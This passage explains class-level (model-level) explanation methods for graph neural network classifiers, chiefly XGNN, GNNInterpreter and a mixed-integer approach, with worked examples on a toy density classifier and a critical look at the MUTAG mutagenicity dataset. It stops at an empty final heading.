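# Explaining a whole graph neural network by generating a graph that represents each class

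## Graph classifiers, and explaining a model rather than a prediction

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule can be treated as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so can an online discussion, with people as nodes and replies as edges. A graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph classifier is a graph neural network that scores a whole graph for each of several classes, such as "causes mutations in bacteria" and "does not". A classifier can be accurate without its users knowing why it assigned a molecule to a class. One way to find out is to generate a new graph that the trained classifier scores very highly for a class, and to use this explanation graph as an indication of what the classifier responds to.

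The network receives a graph as tables of numbers. For a graph with n nodes, the adjacency matrix A has n rows and n columns, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. The node feature matrix X has one row per node, which might record the type of atom in a molecule. Some graphs also have an edge feature matrix Z, with one row per edge, for features such as the type of bond.

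### One molecule through a classifier

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) attached to one of them. As a graph without its hydrogens, it has nine nodes and nine edges. If the data contain seven types of atom, X has nine rows and seven columns, and each row has a single 1 in the column for that atom's type. In *XGNN*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on molecules in this form, and it is small enough to follow from input to output.

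The first stage is message passing, in which each node updates its numbers from those of its neighbours. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one layer of it into three computations: a message for each pair of nodes, an aggregate of the messages arriving at each node, and an update that combines the aggregate with the node's previous vector. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the variant that Yuan and colleagues used, folds all three into one line:

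H′ = f(D^(−1/2) Â D^(−1/2) H W)

H holds the current node vectors (at the start, H = X). Â is the adjacency matrix with 1s added on the diagonal, so that each node keeps a share of its own vector. D holds each node's number of neighbours, dᵢ for node i, counting itself. W is a matrix of learned weights, and f is a simple non-linear function. The two D terms weight neighbour j's contribution to node i by 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), so the contribution is smaller when either node has many connections.

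In nitrobenzene, the nitrogen has three neighbours, so its count is 4. The carbon next to it also has a count of 4, and each oxygen has a count of 2. Before the multiplication by W, the nitrogen's new vector is therefore 0.25 parts nitrogen, 0.25 parts carbon and about 0.71 parts oxygen. The carbon at the far end of the ring has only carbon neighbours, so its vector is still pure carbon. Each further layer carries information one bond further. The classifier has three layers and the far carbon is four bonds from the nitrogen, so that carbon's final vector contains no information about the nitrogen's atom type.

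The three layers widen each node vector from 7 numbers to 32, then 48, then 64. Pooling then combines the nine node vectors into a single graph embedding. This classifier averages them, while other networks take the sum or the maximum. Averaging gives a graph made of two separate copies of nitrobenzene the same embedding as one copy, whereas summing would double it.

Two ordinary fully connected layers turn the embedding into one number per class, the logit. A softmax turns the logits S into probabilities:

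P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

In this literature, "class score" can mean either a class's logit or its probability, and a graph that maximizes one may not maximize the other. For example, logits of 2.0 and 0.5 give probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18, and so do logits of 12.0 and 10.5, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits.

Nothing in this pipeline checks any chemistry. The network will score any matrices of the right shape, including a carbon with seven neighbours.

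### A mask over one graph, or a statement about a class

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, gives instance-level explanations: each one accounts for the prediction on one particular graph. The method looks for a small part of the input graph that is enough to produce the prediction. A graph has far too many subgraphs to try them all, so the method attaches an adjustable number to every edge. A sigmoid function σ squeezes these numbers, the mask M, into the range from 0 to 1, and the method multiplies them into the adjacency matrix entry by entry (⊙). The trained classifier then runs on the faded graph, and gradient descent adjusts M to minimise

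−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X)

where y is the predicted class and P the softmax probability. Additional penalties keep the mask small and push its entries towards 0 or 1. At the end a threshold removes the weak edges, and what remains is the explanation. A second mask can do the same for node features. Ying and colleagues start from a more principled quantity, the mutual information between the prediction and the subgraph, and arrive at this formula as a version cheap enough to compute.

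For nitrobenzene, the mask would have nine numbers, one per bond. If the three bonds around the nitrogen kept high values and the ring bonds dropped to low ones, one would conclude that the nitro group was mainly responsible for the prediction. The remaining edges may not be connected to each other, because pooling combines vectors from the whole graph. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping the largest connected piece when a chemist expects a functional group.

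A model-level explanation describes what leads a classifier to predict a class, without reference to any particular input. An example is "Several nitro groups push this network towards the mutagenic class". GNNExplainer partly provides this. For nodes in the same class, it can align their explanations to that of a reference node and take something like a median of the adjacency matrices to produce a prototype. The alignment is difficult because it is close to the problem of finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share, which is NP-hard (no known method solves every case quickly). The prototype also only summarises explanations of individual inputs. XGNN, the first method to generate class-level explanations for graph networks, instead starts from the classifier and builds a graph that it assigns to the chosen class.

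The main argument for generating a graph for each class is that it saves labour. Somebody has to check explanations to decide whether the network works as intended, and Yuan and colleagues point out that with instance-level methods an expert may have to check many before trusting the model. For a dataset of 188 molecules in two classes, that could mean reading 188 masked molecules instead of one generated graph for each class.

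*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) adds a different argument, taken from Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer. Some classifiers have a default class, which they assign when there is no evidence for another. A molecule is put in the default class because of something it lacks, so a mask over its edges has nothing correct to highlight and will probably highlight something anyway. This seems a stronger reason to explain the whole model than saved labour, since examining more masks would not fix the problem, but it applies only to networks with a default class.

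Yuan and colleagues concede, without elaborating, that model-level explanations are "less precise" than instance-level ones. A class-level graph does not explain why a particular disputed molecule got its label, and it may show a pattern that the molecule does not contain. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey from the same group (Yuan, Yu and colleagues), adds that generated patterns may not exist in the real world and that people may then be unable to understand them, whereas a mask always selects from a real input. Model-level explanations therefore save labour only if people can understand the generated graphs. The survey recommends using both kinds of method together.

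### What worked for images, and why graphs are harder

The idea of generating an input to suit a network comes from computer vision. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what a single unit deep inside a network responds to. They looked for the image x, of fixed overall size ρ, that excites the unit most:

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

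The procedure starts from random pixels. It computes how the unit's activation h would change with each pixel, moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises h, rescales the image, and repeats until the activation stops rising. Unlike in ordinary training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the input changes. Erhan and colleagues ran it on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural photographs, with nine random starting points per unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation of a unit three layers up is a complicated function that could in principle have many separate peaks.

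Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, moved from hidden units to classes. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and for a class c they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term penalises extreme pixel values and λ sets how heavily. They chose the logit S_c over the softmax probability because the probability of one class can also rise when the logits of the others fall. When they tried the probability, the images came out less clear. The same paper also introduced an instance-level method, the saliency map, which ranks the pixels of a given photograph by their influence on the class logit. Both techniques use the same derivative, the rate at which the logit changes with each pixel. The saliency map reads it off once, at a real image; the class picture comes from following it, step after step, to an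 image that nobody took.

Those early pictures were often hard to recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new penalties to address this, and *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used a trained image generator to produce images that look almost real. The improvement came from tighter limits on what could count as an image. With a generator, however, a viewer can no longer be sure how much of the picture comes from the classifier and how much from the generator.

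Yuan and colleagues give three reasons why the technique does not carry over directly to graphs. First, edges are discrete. Following a gradient may mean increasing an entry in the adjacency matrix by 0.01, but a graph cannot have 0.01 of an edge. Second, allowing fractional edges would not help much, because abstract graphs are hard to read. People can recognise a dog in a blurred picture, but not a molecule in a set of atoms where every pair shares 0.37 of a bond. Third, many domains have pass-or-fail rules, such as the limit that valency puts on an atom's bonds, and these rules provide no gradient for an optimiser to follow.

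Discrete edges make gradient-based optimisation difficult but not impossible. GNNExplainer optimised fractional edges in 2019, and Wang and Shen later used gradient methods to generate class-level graphs. But according to the survey, any mask value strictly between 0 and 1 may introduce new meaning or noise into the input. A classifier trained only on whole edges may respond to a fractional edge in ways that reveal little about how it treats real graphs. Even when the optimisation runs smoothly, the generated graph still has to be legible and obey the rules of its domain.

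### Five datasets

Experiments in this field reuse the same few datasets. The table gives their average graph sizes and the classifiers that Wang and Shen trained on them.

| Dataset | Classes | Features | Average nodes | Average edges | Classifier and pooling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 2 | atom type | 17.93 | 19.79 | GCN, mean | 94.68% |
| Is_Acyclic | 2 | none | 28.46 | 30.04 | GCN, maximum | 100% |
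| Motif | 5 | node colour | 57.07 | 77.36 | GCN, mean | 99.64% |
| Shape | 5 | none | 30.17 | 71.86 | GCN, mean | 97.25% |
| Cyclicity | 3 | edge colour | 52.51 | 52.76 | NNConv, mean | 99.21% |

Yuan and colleagues trained their own classifiers on MUTAG and Is_Acyclic, both with mean pooling, and reached training accuracies of 96.3% and 97.8%, respectively. Two papers that report results on the same dataset may therefore be explaining different networks.

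MUTAG is the only one of the five datasets with real data. It contains 188 compounds, divided into two classes by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. The graphs leave out hydrogen, so an NH2 group appears as a single nitrogen node, and a carbon with only one neighbour in the graph is chemically valid because hydrogens account for its remaining bonds.

The data go back to Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues (1991), in *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*. They collected published results of the Ames test, a standard bacterial test for mutagens, and fitted a model to 188 compounds. A compound's mutagenicity depended mainly on its hydrophobicity, measured by how it divides between octanol and water, and on the energy of its lowest unoccupied molecular orbital, which roughly reflects how readily the molecule accepts an electron.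 Compounds with three or more fused rings were also much more potent than those with one or two. A later review, *Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship (QSAR) Studies on the Toxic Effects of Nitroaromatic Compounds*, also reports hydrophobicity and this orbital energy as indicators of mutagenicity.

Papers on graph explanation give a simpler account. Yuan and colleagues treat carbon rings and NO2 groups as the known mutagenic patterns. Wang and Shen are more careful, and write that molecules with more NO2 are more likely to be mutagenic and that carbon rings occur in both classes. But the 1991 study covered only nitro compounds. If every molecule has a nitro group, the presence of one cannot separate the classes, though the number of groups or their surroundings might. Nitrobenzene itself is not mutagenic according to *Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, a collection from Japanese drug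 manufacturers, and neither were five of the nine nitrobenzenes tested there. So when an explanation graph for the mutagenic class contains many NO2 groups, its agreement with "known chemistry" is weaker support than it looks.

The dataset that the GNNExplainer paper calls "MUTAG" has 4,337 molecules. Homberg notes in *The Mutagenicity Dataset* that this is a different and larger collection than MUTAG, properly called Mutagenicity. The carbon rings, NH2 and NO2 groups that GNNExplainer picked out come from Mutagenicity.

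The other four datasets are synthetic, so the rule behind the labels is known exactly, but the network may have learned a cruder rule. For example, in Is_Acyclic, which Yuan and colleagues built, the cyclic class consists of grids, simple cycles, wheels and circular ladders, and the acyclic class consists of stars, paths and trees. All of these graphs are connected, and a connected graph contains a cycle exactly when its nodes have two or more neighbours on average. Yuan and colleagues gave their network each node's number of neighbours as its starting feature and averaged over nodes at the end, so the network could do well by estimating this average without detecting any cycles.

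Wang and Shen made the remaining three datasets. For Motif, they took the 11,534 graphs in the Rome collection, which have 10 to 100 nodes each, randomly gave each node one of five colours, and attached a small coloured motif to each graph by a single edge. Four of the classes are defined by their motif, which is a House (a square with a triangle on top), a House-X (a House with both diagonals of the square), Complete-4 (four nodes all joined to one another) or Complete-5 (the same with five nodes). Graphs in the fifth class, Others, have one of these motifs with an edge missing, so the network has to distinguish complete motifs from incomplete ones.

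Shape has no features, and its classes differ only in overall form. A Lollipop is a fully connected head with a tail, a Wheel is a ring whose nodes all connect to a central hub, and Grid and Star graphs have the shapes their names suggest. The Others class contains random graphs. Wang and Shen added stray edges to the graphs in every class, increasing the number of edges by up to a fifth.

Graphs in Cyclicity have red and green edges. Wang and Shen again started from the Rome graphs and removed edges until at most one cycle remained. They painted that cycle in one colour, then gave one of its edges a random colour. If the whole cycle is red or green, the graph is labelled Red-Cyclic or Green-Cyclic. If one edge differs, the graph is labelled Acyclic, as are graphs with no cycle. An explanation graph for the Acyclic class can therefore contain a cycle and still be correct.

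## What is maximised, and why the class score alone is not enough

Yuan and colleagues state the task of explaining a class as a single optimisation problem:

G* = argmax_G P(f(G) = c)

Here f is the trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and c is the class to explain. P(f(G) = c) is the softmax probability of class c for the input graph G. The argmax, G*, is the graph with the highest such probability and serves as the explanation graph for the class. The number of nodes, the edges and the node features can all vary.

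The formula does not include the training data, so G* need not resemble any graph in the dataset or obey the rules of its domain. There are also too many possible graphs to find G* by trying them all. For a graph the size of nitrobenzene, with nine nodes and seven possible types of atom, there are 7⁹ ways to assign the atoms and 2³⁶ ways to choose the edges, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Many of these are the same graph with its nodes numbered differently, but nine nodes have only 362,880 orderings, so more than 7 trillion different graphs remain. Most methods therefore look for a graph that scores highly, even if it doesn't have the highest possible score. Even a perfect search would leave another difficulty, which is easiest to see in a classifier small enough to solve by hand.

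### A classifier that measures density

Suppose that a classifier has to separate connected graphs that contain a cycle from connected graphs that do not. Its training data are rings and trees with up to 39 nodes. Every node starts with the value 1. A single message-passing layer adds up the values of a node's neighbours, which gives the node's degree (its number of neighbours), then subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0:

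h = max(0, degree − 1)

Mean pooling averages h over the nodes. The result, H, is a graph embedding with a single number in it. The last layer turns it into a logit for "cyclic":

S = 20(H − 0.95)

The logit for "acyclic" is always 0, so the probability of "cyclic" is 1/(1 + e^(−S)), and the classifier predicts "cyclic" whenever S is positive.

In a connected graph with n nodes (at least 2) and m edges, every node has at least one neighbour, so the cut-off at 0 never comes into play. Each edge adds 1 to the degree of two nodes. The degrees therefore sum to 2m, and

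H = (2m − n)/n = 2m/n − 1

A tree, which is a connected graph without a cycle, has exactly n − 1 edges if it has n nodes. Its H is 1 − 2/n, which is below 0.95 when n is below 40. A connected graph with a cycle has at least n edges, so its H is at least 1. The classifier therefore correctly classifies every connected graph of 2 to 39 nodes, including kinds that were not in its training data. A tree with 40 nodes gets a logit of exactly 0, and the classifier labels all larger trees cyclic.

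| Graph | Nodes | Edges | H | Logit for "cyclic" | Probability of "cyclic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 5 | 4 | 0.6 | −7 | 0.0009 |
| Ring of any size | n | n | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Complete graph (all nodes joined to one another) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 21 | almost 1 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 10 | 3 | 41 | almost 1 |
| Triangle beside a separate 5-node path | 8 | 7 | 0.75 | −4 | 0.018 |

The complete graph on five nodes has the highest score for "cyclic" of any graph with at most five nodes. Its logit is 41 times that of any ring, and it resembles no graph in the training data. It still accurately indicates how the classifier works, because the classifier measures the number of edges per node, and this graph has the most possible with five nodes.

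Someone who saw this graph might suspect a density rule and test it by adding a path to a graph that contains a cycle. In the last row of the table, the triangle's three nodes and the path's three inner nodes each have h = 1, and the path's two ends have h = 0. The average is 6/8, so under the density rule the classifier labels the graph acyclic although it contains a triangle. Someone who had seen a ring instead would have had no reason to look for this error.

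The highest-scoring connected graph for "acyclic" is a single edge joining two nodes, so only the explanation graphs for the cyclic class contain cycles. Yuan and colleagues found the same contrast in their Is_Acyclic network and concluded that the network very likely detects circular structures. But a density rule would also have produced this contrast, so their graphs cannot exclude that possibility.

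### Logit, probability or margin

With two classes, the graph with the highest probability is, in exact arithmetic, also the graph with the largest difference between the two logits. In practice, the probability levels off near 1. It is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ below 1 for the complete graph on four nodes, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1 for the one on five. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual kind in neural networks, rounds both to 1. A search that compares probabilities would treat the two graphs as tied, and a search that follows gradients would find a gradient of almost zero. Gaines, Zhu and Bi (2025), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with mixed-integer programming*, give this as a reason not to maximise the probability, which is what Yuan and colleagues do.

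Wang and Shen maximise the logit of the target class instead. A logit does not flatten out, but it does not determine any prediction on its own. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so two networks could make identical predictions on every possible graph even though different graphs maximise their "cyclic" logits.

Gaines and colleagues found a case of this in a trained network. Their classifier separated stars from wheels and got every training graph right, yet the training graph with the highest wheel logit was a star. Its star logit was higher still. A search for the highest wheel logit could thus return a star. Gaines and colleagues maximise the margin between the target class and its closest rival:

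S_c(G) − max_{k≠c} S_k(G)

They also considered a weighted sum in which only the target logit counts positively, but a search could increase that sum by pushing one rival logit very far down while another stayed above the target. The margin, which is the target logit minus the largest rival logit, is positive only when the classifier predicts the target class c. For two classes, it equals the log odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the predicted probability of c. For K classes, it exceeds the log odds by at most log(K − 1), which is about 1.39 for five classes. It therefore ranks graphs almost as the probability does, but doesn't flatten as the probability does near 0 and 1.

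The margin, like the probability, can rise when rival logits fall, so the objection that Simonyan and colleagues raised to the probability applies to it too. But the margin still seems the better choice for explaining predictions, because a classifier's prediction depends only on which logit is largest, so evidence against the rivals helps put a graph in a class. In the density example the choice makes no difference, since the rival logit is always 0.

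### Pooling and size

How a network pools its node vectors affects whether repeating a pattern raises the score. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that a mean preserves only the proportions of the different node vectors, a maximum ignores repeats, and a sum can preserve the full counts.

Under mean pooling, the score can rise with the share of nodes that belong to a favourable pattern. In an experiment on their MUTAG network, Wang and Shen took 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 10 nodes and attached 15 more nodes to each, in five groups of three. Zero to five of these groups were NO2 groups, and the rest were random. The average probability of "mutagenic" was 0.02 with no NO2 groups, 0.24 with three and 0.93 with five. Wang and Shen conclude that the network responds to the number of NO2 groups. But each NO2 group replaced a random group of the same size, so the share of nodes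 in NO2 groups rose along with their number. Because this network uses mean pooling, the increase in probability was probably due to the share, and five NO2 groups in a much larger molecule might have far less effect.

With sum pooling, repeating a pattern can directly raise the class score. If the last layer is linear and one copy of a pattern adds a positive amount a to the logit, then k separate copies add ka, so the score has no maximum unless the size of the graph is limited. Wang and Shen therefore penalise the number of edges to stop explanation graphs from growing without bound as a pattern repeats.

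With maximum pooling, a second copy does not raise the score, and very different graphs can tie. If the density classifier took the maximum of h instead of the mean, a star with five nodes and the complete graph on five nodes would both get H = 3, since each has a node with four neighbours. Chance in the search would determine which one appeared as the explanation.

Mean pooling still needs a size limit. In the density classifier, the complete graph on n nodes has H = n − 2 and a logit of 20(n − 2.95), which grows without bound as n increases. The limit also affects which graph the user sees. The best graph with at most three nodes is a triangle, which looks like a ring, but with four or five nodes it is a densely connected graph. Yuan and colleagues generated graphs under several limits for their Is_Acyclic network, and the best cyclic graph with at most three nodes reached a probability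 of only 0.7544, which they note is the highest for any graph of that size. Generating graphs under several limits is more informative than generating a single graph because it shows how much each extra node adds to the classifier's score.

Gaines and colleagues fix the number of nodes in advance, then use a solver to find the graph with the largest margin. They represent each possible edge by a variable that must be 0 or 1, and each layer of the network by linear constraints. The solver first lets the edge variables take fractional values. Solving this easier problem gives an upper bound on the margin of every graph in a region of the search space. If the bound is no higher than the best margin found so far, the solver discards the region. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the process. Once no regions remain, the best graph found is provably the best of its size. If the solver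 stops early, the bound still shows how much better another graph could be at most.

This removes doubts about the search. For the density classifier with five nodes, it would return the complete graph and a proof that no graph scores higher.

### An extreme graph or a typical one

The complete graph on five nodes helps explain what drives the density classifier's score, but it doesn't show what a typical graph from the cyclic class looks like. A ring would do that far better. One graph cannot serve both purposes here, because the classifier gives its highest scores to graphs unlike the ones it was trained on.

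Wang and Shen found the same conflict in MUTAG. Their objective includes a term that keeps the explanation graph close to the training data. Without it, the search produced graphs with a much higher mutagenic logit but no NO2 groups. They consider these graphs uninformative because they want to know how the network classifies real molecules. But someone planning to use the network on unfamiliar molecules might want to know that it gives such high logits to graphs without NO2. The evidence for either view is thin, because the comparison shows only two graphs of each kind, for one class. It also reports only the mutagenic logit, so the non-mutagenic logit may have risen as well.

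A high probability can also be uninformative. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two graphs that its MUTAG network assigns to the non-mutagenic class with nearly 100% probability. One has an edge between almost every pair of nodes, and the other is little more than a path. The network may be assigning graphs to this class by default. When Wang and Shen gave their own MUTAG network 1,000 random graphs of about the same size as the real molecules, the average probability of "non-mutagenic" was 0.93. If most graphs score close to 1 for a class, maximising the score hardly narrows down what the explanation graph will look like.

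Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, put the two aims into one objective for inputs of any kind:

log P(c | x) + log p(x)

The first term is the classifier's response to the input x. The second comes from a separate model of how common such inputs are in the data. By Bayes' rule, the sum equals log p(x | c) plus a constant, so the x that maximises it is the most likely input given the class. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, only the images generated with a model of the data looked sharp and realistic, but the class score could not distinguish them from the rest because the classifier assigned every image to its class with full certainty.

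How strong the second term should be depends on the purpose. Montavon and colleagues warn that if the data model is fitted too closely, the search maximises mainly p(x), which can hide a classifier's failures. They therefore recommend a weak data model for checking a classifier. For learning about a class that the classifier already predicts correctly, the greater risk is a data model so loose that the result lies far from any real example.

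The density classifier makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Every ring has H = 1, so one can penalise a graph for the distance of its H from 1, with a weight λ:

20(H − 0.95) − λ(H − 1)²

This is highest at H = 1 + 10/λ. With λ = 5 the best H is 3, as in the complete graph on five nodes. With λ = 10 it is 2, as in the complete graph on four. With λ = 100 it is 1.1, as in a ring of 20 nodes with one extra edge across it. The classifier is the same in all three cases and does not determine which λ is correct.

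Gaines and colleagues object to such penalties because nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network, so there is no known answer to tune the weight against. Adjusting the weight until the pictures look plausible makes people more likely to accept a spurious explanation. They use no penalty and report that their graphs are still recognisably similar to the training data. This is some evidence that the class score can be enough for certain networks, at least when the search also fixes the number of nodes and requires a connected graph, as theirs does. It would not be enough for the density classifier, whose highest-scoring graph under the same conditions is still the complete graph.

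A limit on size cannot replace a measure of how typical a graph is, because a small graph can be as untypical as a large one. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) describes explanation methods in general as combining a class term with a constraint on information, and it classifies the constraint in both XGNN and GNNInterpreter as a size constraint. For instance-level explanations, such a constraint prevents the method from returning the whole input graph, but a class-level search has no input graph to return.

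Chen and colleagues also define a model-level explanation graph more strictly than Yuan and colleagues do. It must be a distinctive subgraph that is common among the graphs the classifier puts in the class, and the classifier must put the subgraph itself in that class. The complete graph on five nodes doesn't meet this definition, because no ring contains it. Rings of different sizes share only paths, and the density classifier labels short paths acyclic. So no graph meets the definition unless many of the rings are the same size.

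### Four sources of realism

Methods that keep explanation graphs realistic differ mainly in where their standard of realism comes from.

**Hand-written rules.** XGNN penalises graphs that break hand-written rules about what a graph in the domain must look like, and Gaines and colleagues point out that their solver can impose such rules as strict constraints. These rules exclude impossible graphs but don't make the result typical. For example, five carbon atoms all bonded to one another pass a valency check, since each has four bonds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs may not be real compounds, because valency is the only chemical rule they use. A rule that no node may have more than two neighbours would make the density search return a ring, but only someone who already had a ring in mind would write that rule.

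A rule can also come from statistics. Yue and colleagues reject any graph whose number of edges per node is more than three standard deviations from the class average. For the non-mutagenic class, the average is 1.12 and the standard deviation 0.044, so the accepted range is roughly 0.99 to 1.25, which excludes both of their meaningless graphs. They then score the remaining graphs by v = ∛(s·p·d), where s is the similarity to the class's average embedding, p is the class probability, and d falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of edges per node moves away from the average. This score can penalise a real molecule for being small. Nitrobenzene has nine edges and nine nodes, so it passes the filter, but its d is only about 0.02. Even with perfect values for s and p, its v could not exceed 0.29, against 0.63 for the graph that Yue and colleagues present as a valid explanation.

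**Closeness to the class's average embedding.** GNNInterpreter favours graphs whose embeddings in the classifier point in a similar direction to the class average. This needs no domain knowledge, but it cannot detect differences that the embedding does not record. In the density classifier, a triangle with a long tail has the same embedding as a ring. The complete graph would also pass, because the embedding is a single positive number and so always points in the same direction. The two meaningless graphs from Yue and colleagues both had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

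**A generator trained on real graphs.** Yue and colleagues train a network to produce graphs that raise the class probability and that a second network cannot tell from the training data. Other methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic graphs. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) applies this idea to a network that classifies authors in a bibliographic database. The explanation graph for every author class reached a probability of 1.0. As with generated photographs, some features of these graphs may come from the generator rather than from the network being explained.

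A search can choose among pieces that already occur in real graphs, such as rings and functional groups. Gaines and colleagues describe PAGE, a method that never goes beyond the training data. It groups the training graphs of a class by their embeddings, finds subgraphs that the members of each group share, and keeps those with the highest class probability. If the training graphs were rings, PAGE could return only rings or pieces of rings, never the complete graph on five nodes. A user would then have no hint that the classifier was measuring density.

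## Building the graph one edge at a time

XGNN starts from a single node and adds one edge at a time until the graph reaches a preset size. A second neural network, the generator, chooses each edge. The generator has no correct edges to learn from, so Yuan and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning. It adds an edge, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. Most of the reward comes from the classifier's probability for the target class. XGNN needs only this probability from the classifier, not the gradient, so it can score graphs in which every edge is either present or absent.

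### Choosing an edge

In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the graph built so far. It usually starts as a single node, such as a carbon atom for organic molecules, but users can supply their own starting graph.

An action is a choice of two nodes to join. The start node must already be in the graph. The end node can be any other node in the graph or a new one from a candidate set, which holds one node of each available type. The set has seven nodes for MUTAG and one for Is_Acyclic, whose nodes have no types. Joining two existing nodes creates a cycle. Any graph that XGNN grows from a single node is connected, because each new node is joined to one already in the graph. No action removes a node or an edge.

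In XGNN, the generator is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. It adds the candidate nodes to the current graph without connecting them and runs three graph convolution layers over all the nodes. A small network turns each node's vector into a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The start node must come from the current graph, so a mask sets the candidates' probabilities to zero before the generator samples a start node. A second small network then scores every node using its vector and the start node's vector. This time the mask rules out only the start node, and the generator samples the end node.

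Suppose XGNN is explaining the mutagenic class and has built a chain of three atoms, C–N–O. The generator scores ten nodes, the three in the chain and the seven candidates. It draws the nitrogen as the start node, with probability 0.5, and the candidate oxygen as the end node, with probability 0.2. Adding an edge between them gives a carbon atom with a nitro group.

### Reward, training and roll-back

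The reward for a step has three parts:

R = [P(G′) − 1/ℓ] + λ₁ · mean[P(F) − 1/ℓ] + λ₂ · R_rule

G′ is the new graph, P is the softmax probability of the target class, and ℓ is the number of classes. Subtracting 1/ℓ makes the first part negative when the classifier gives the target class less than an even share of the probability.

For the second part, the current generator completes G′ ten times, and the classifier scores each finished graph F. These trial completions, called rollouts, matter because an edge may improve the score only after later edges are added. When XGNN builds a ring, for example, every edge before the last one produces only a path.

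The third part of the reward, R_rule, penalises broken rules. XGNN may not join the same two nodes twice, exceed the node limit or, in molecules, give an atom more neighbours than its valency allows. On Is_Acyclic, R_rule is −1 if a step breaks a rule, and both weights λ in the reward are 1. On MUTAG, a broken rule sets the whole reward to −1.

In the example, suppose the classifier gives the carbon with its nitro group a probability of 0.6 and the ten finished graphs an average probability of 0.8. The reward is then (0.6 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4.

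To learn from this number, the generator uses a policy gradient. If p(a) is the probability of action a and R(a) its reward, the expected reward is Σ p(a)R(a). With the rewards treated as fixed numbers, its gradient is

Σ p(a) R(a) ∇log p(a)

because ∇p(a) = p(a)∇log p(a). This is the average of R(a)∇log p(a) over actions drawn from the generator, so even a single draw gives a rough estimate of it. The loss for one step is

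L = −R · [log p(start) + log p(end)]

In the example, the loss is −0.4 × (log 0.5 + log 0.2), or about 0.92. Reducing it raises both probabilities, so the generator becomes more likely to complete a nitro group. Yuan and colleagues print the loss as −R times a sum of two cross-entropies. Cross-entropy is normally −log p, so minimizing this formula would discourage rewarded actions. The minus sign is probably a misprint.

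The generator could also have sampled the oxygen already bonded to the nitrogen, since the mask does not exclude it. This would have repeated an edge and earned a reward of −1, and training would have lowered the probabilities of both choices. XGNN would then have undone the step, as it does whenever the reward is negative.

This roll-back has a drawback that Yuan and colleagues do not discuss. With two classes, λ₁ = 1 and no broken rules, the reward simplifies to

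R = P(G′) + mean P(F) − 1

XGNN therefore keeps an edge only if the two probabilities add up to at least 1. If the new graph scores close to 0, almost every rollout has to score close to 1.

The density classifier from the previous section shows how this can stop a search. To explain "cyclic", XGNN would first join a second node to its starting node. Each node then has one neighbour, so H = 0, the logit is −19, and the probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. XGNN would keep this edge only if the average probability of the finished graphs were within six billionths of 1. There is no other first edge to try, so the search would almost certainly stay at a single node, even though two edges after the first would make a triangle, which scores 0.73. The generator would also learn little from the rollouts, because the loss covers only the edge under consideration, not the edges that complete the trial graphs.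 Starting from a triangle would avoid the problem, but only a user who already suspected that cycles mattered would do that.

### What XGNN generated

On Yuan and colleagues' Is_Acyclic classifier, XGNN generated cycles only for the "cyclic" class. No graph with three nodes beats XGNN's score of 0.7544, which is easy to verify because the only connected graphs of that size are a path and a triangle. Yuan and colleagues do not report a similar check for larger graphs, where a search could more easily miss the best one.

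For MUTAG, generation started from a carbon atom and was repeated with several node limits. Carbon rings and NO2 groups were common in the graphs for the "mutagenic" class, while chlorine was common in those for "non-mutagenic". Combinations of chlorine, bromine and fluorine always led to a non-mutagenic prediction.

They then fixed the limit at five nodes and explained the "mutagenic" class again from different starting atoms. XGNN found high-scoring graphs from every starting atom. When it began with carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, iodine or fluorine, some of the graphs again contained carbon rings or NO2. No graph could have contained both as separate groups, because even the smallest ring and an NO2 group need six atoms together. The rings were also too small to be nitrobenzene's six-carbon ring.

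Some of these mutagenic graphs contained chlorine, which contradicted the earlier pattern. Yuan and colleagues suggest that if all graphs with chlorine should be non-mutagenic, the classifier has a flaw that its developers could correct by emphasising such graphs in training. But they give no chemical reason to expect chlorine to make a compound harmless. The classifier may also be consistent, because it averages over all the atoms, so chlorine could lower the mutagenic score while the other atoms raise it by more. When chlorine is the starting atom, XGNN cannot remove it and can only search for neighbours that outweigh it.

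The chlorine in the non-mutagenic graphs may mean even less. Wang and Shen's MUTAG classifier called most random graphs non-mutagenic, and if the classifier here does too, many other atoms would have worked as well as chlorine. One could test this by replacing the chlorine atoms with carbon and checking whether the predicted probability of the non-mutagenic class falls.

### Attempts to repeat the results

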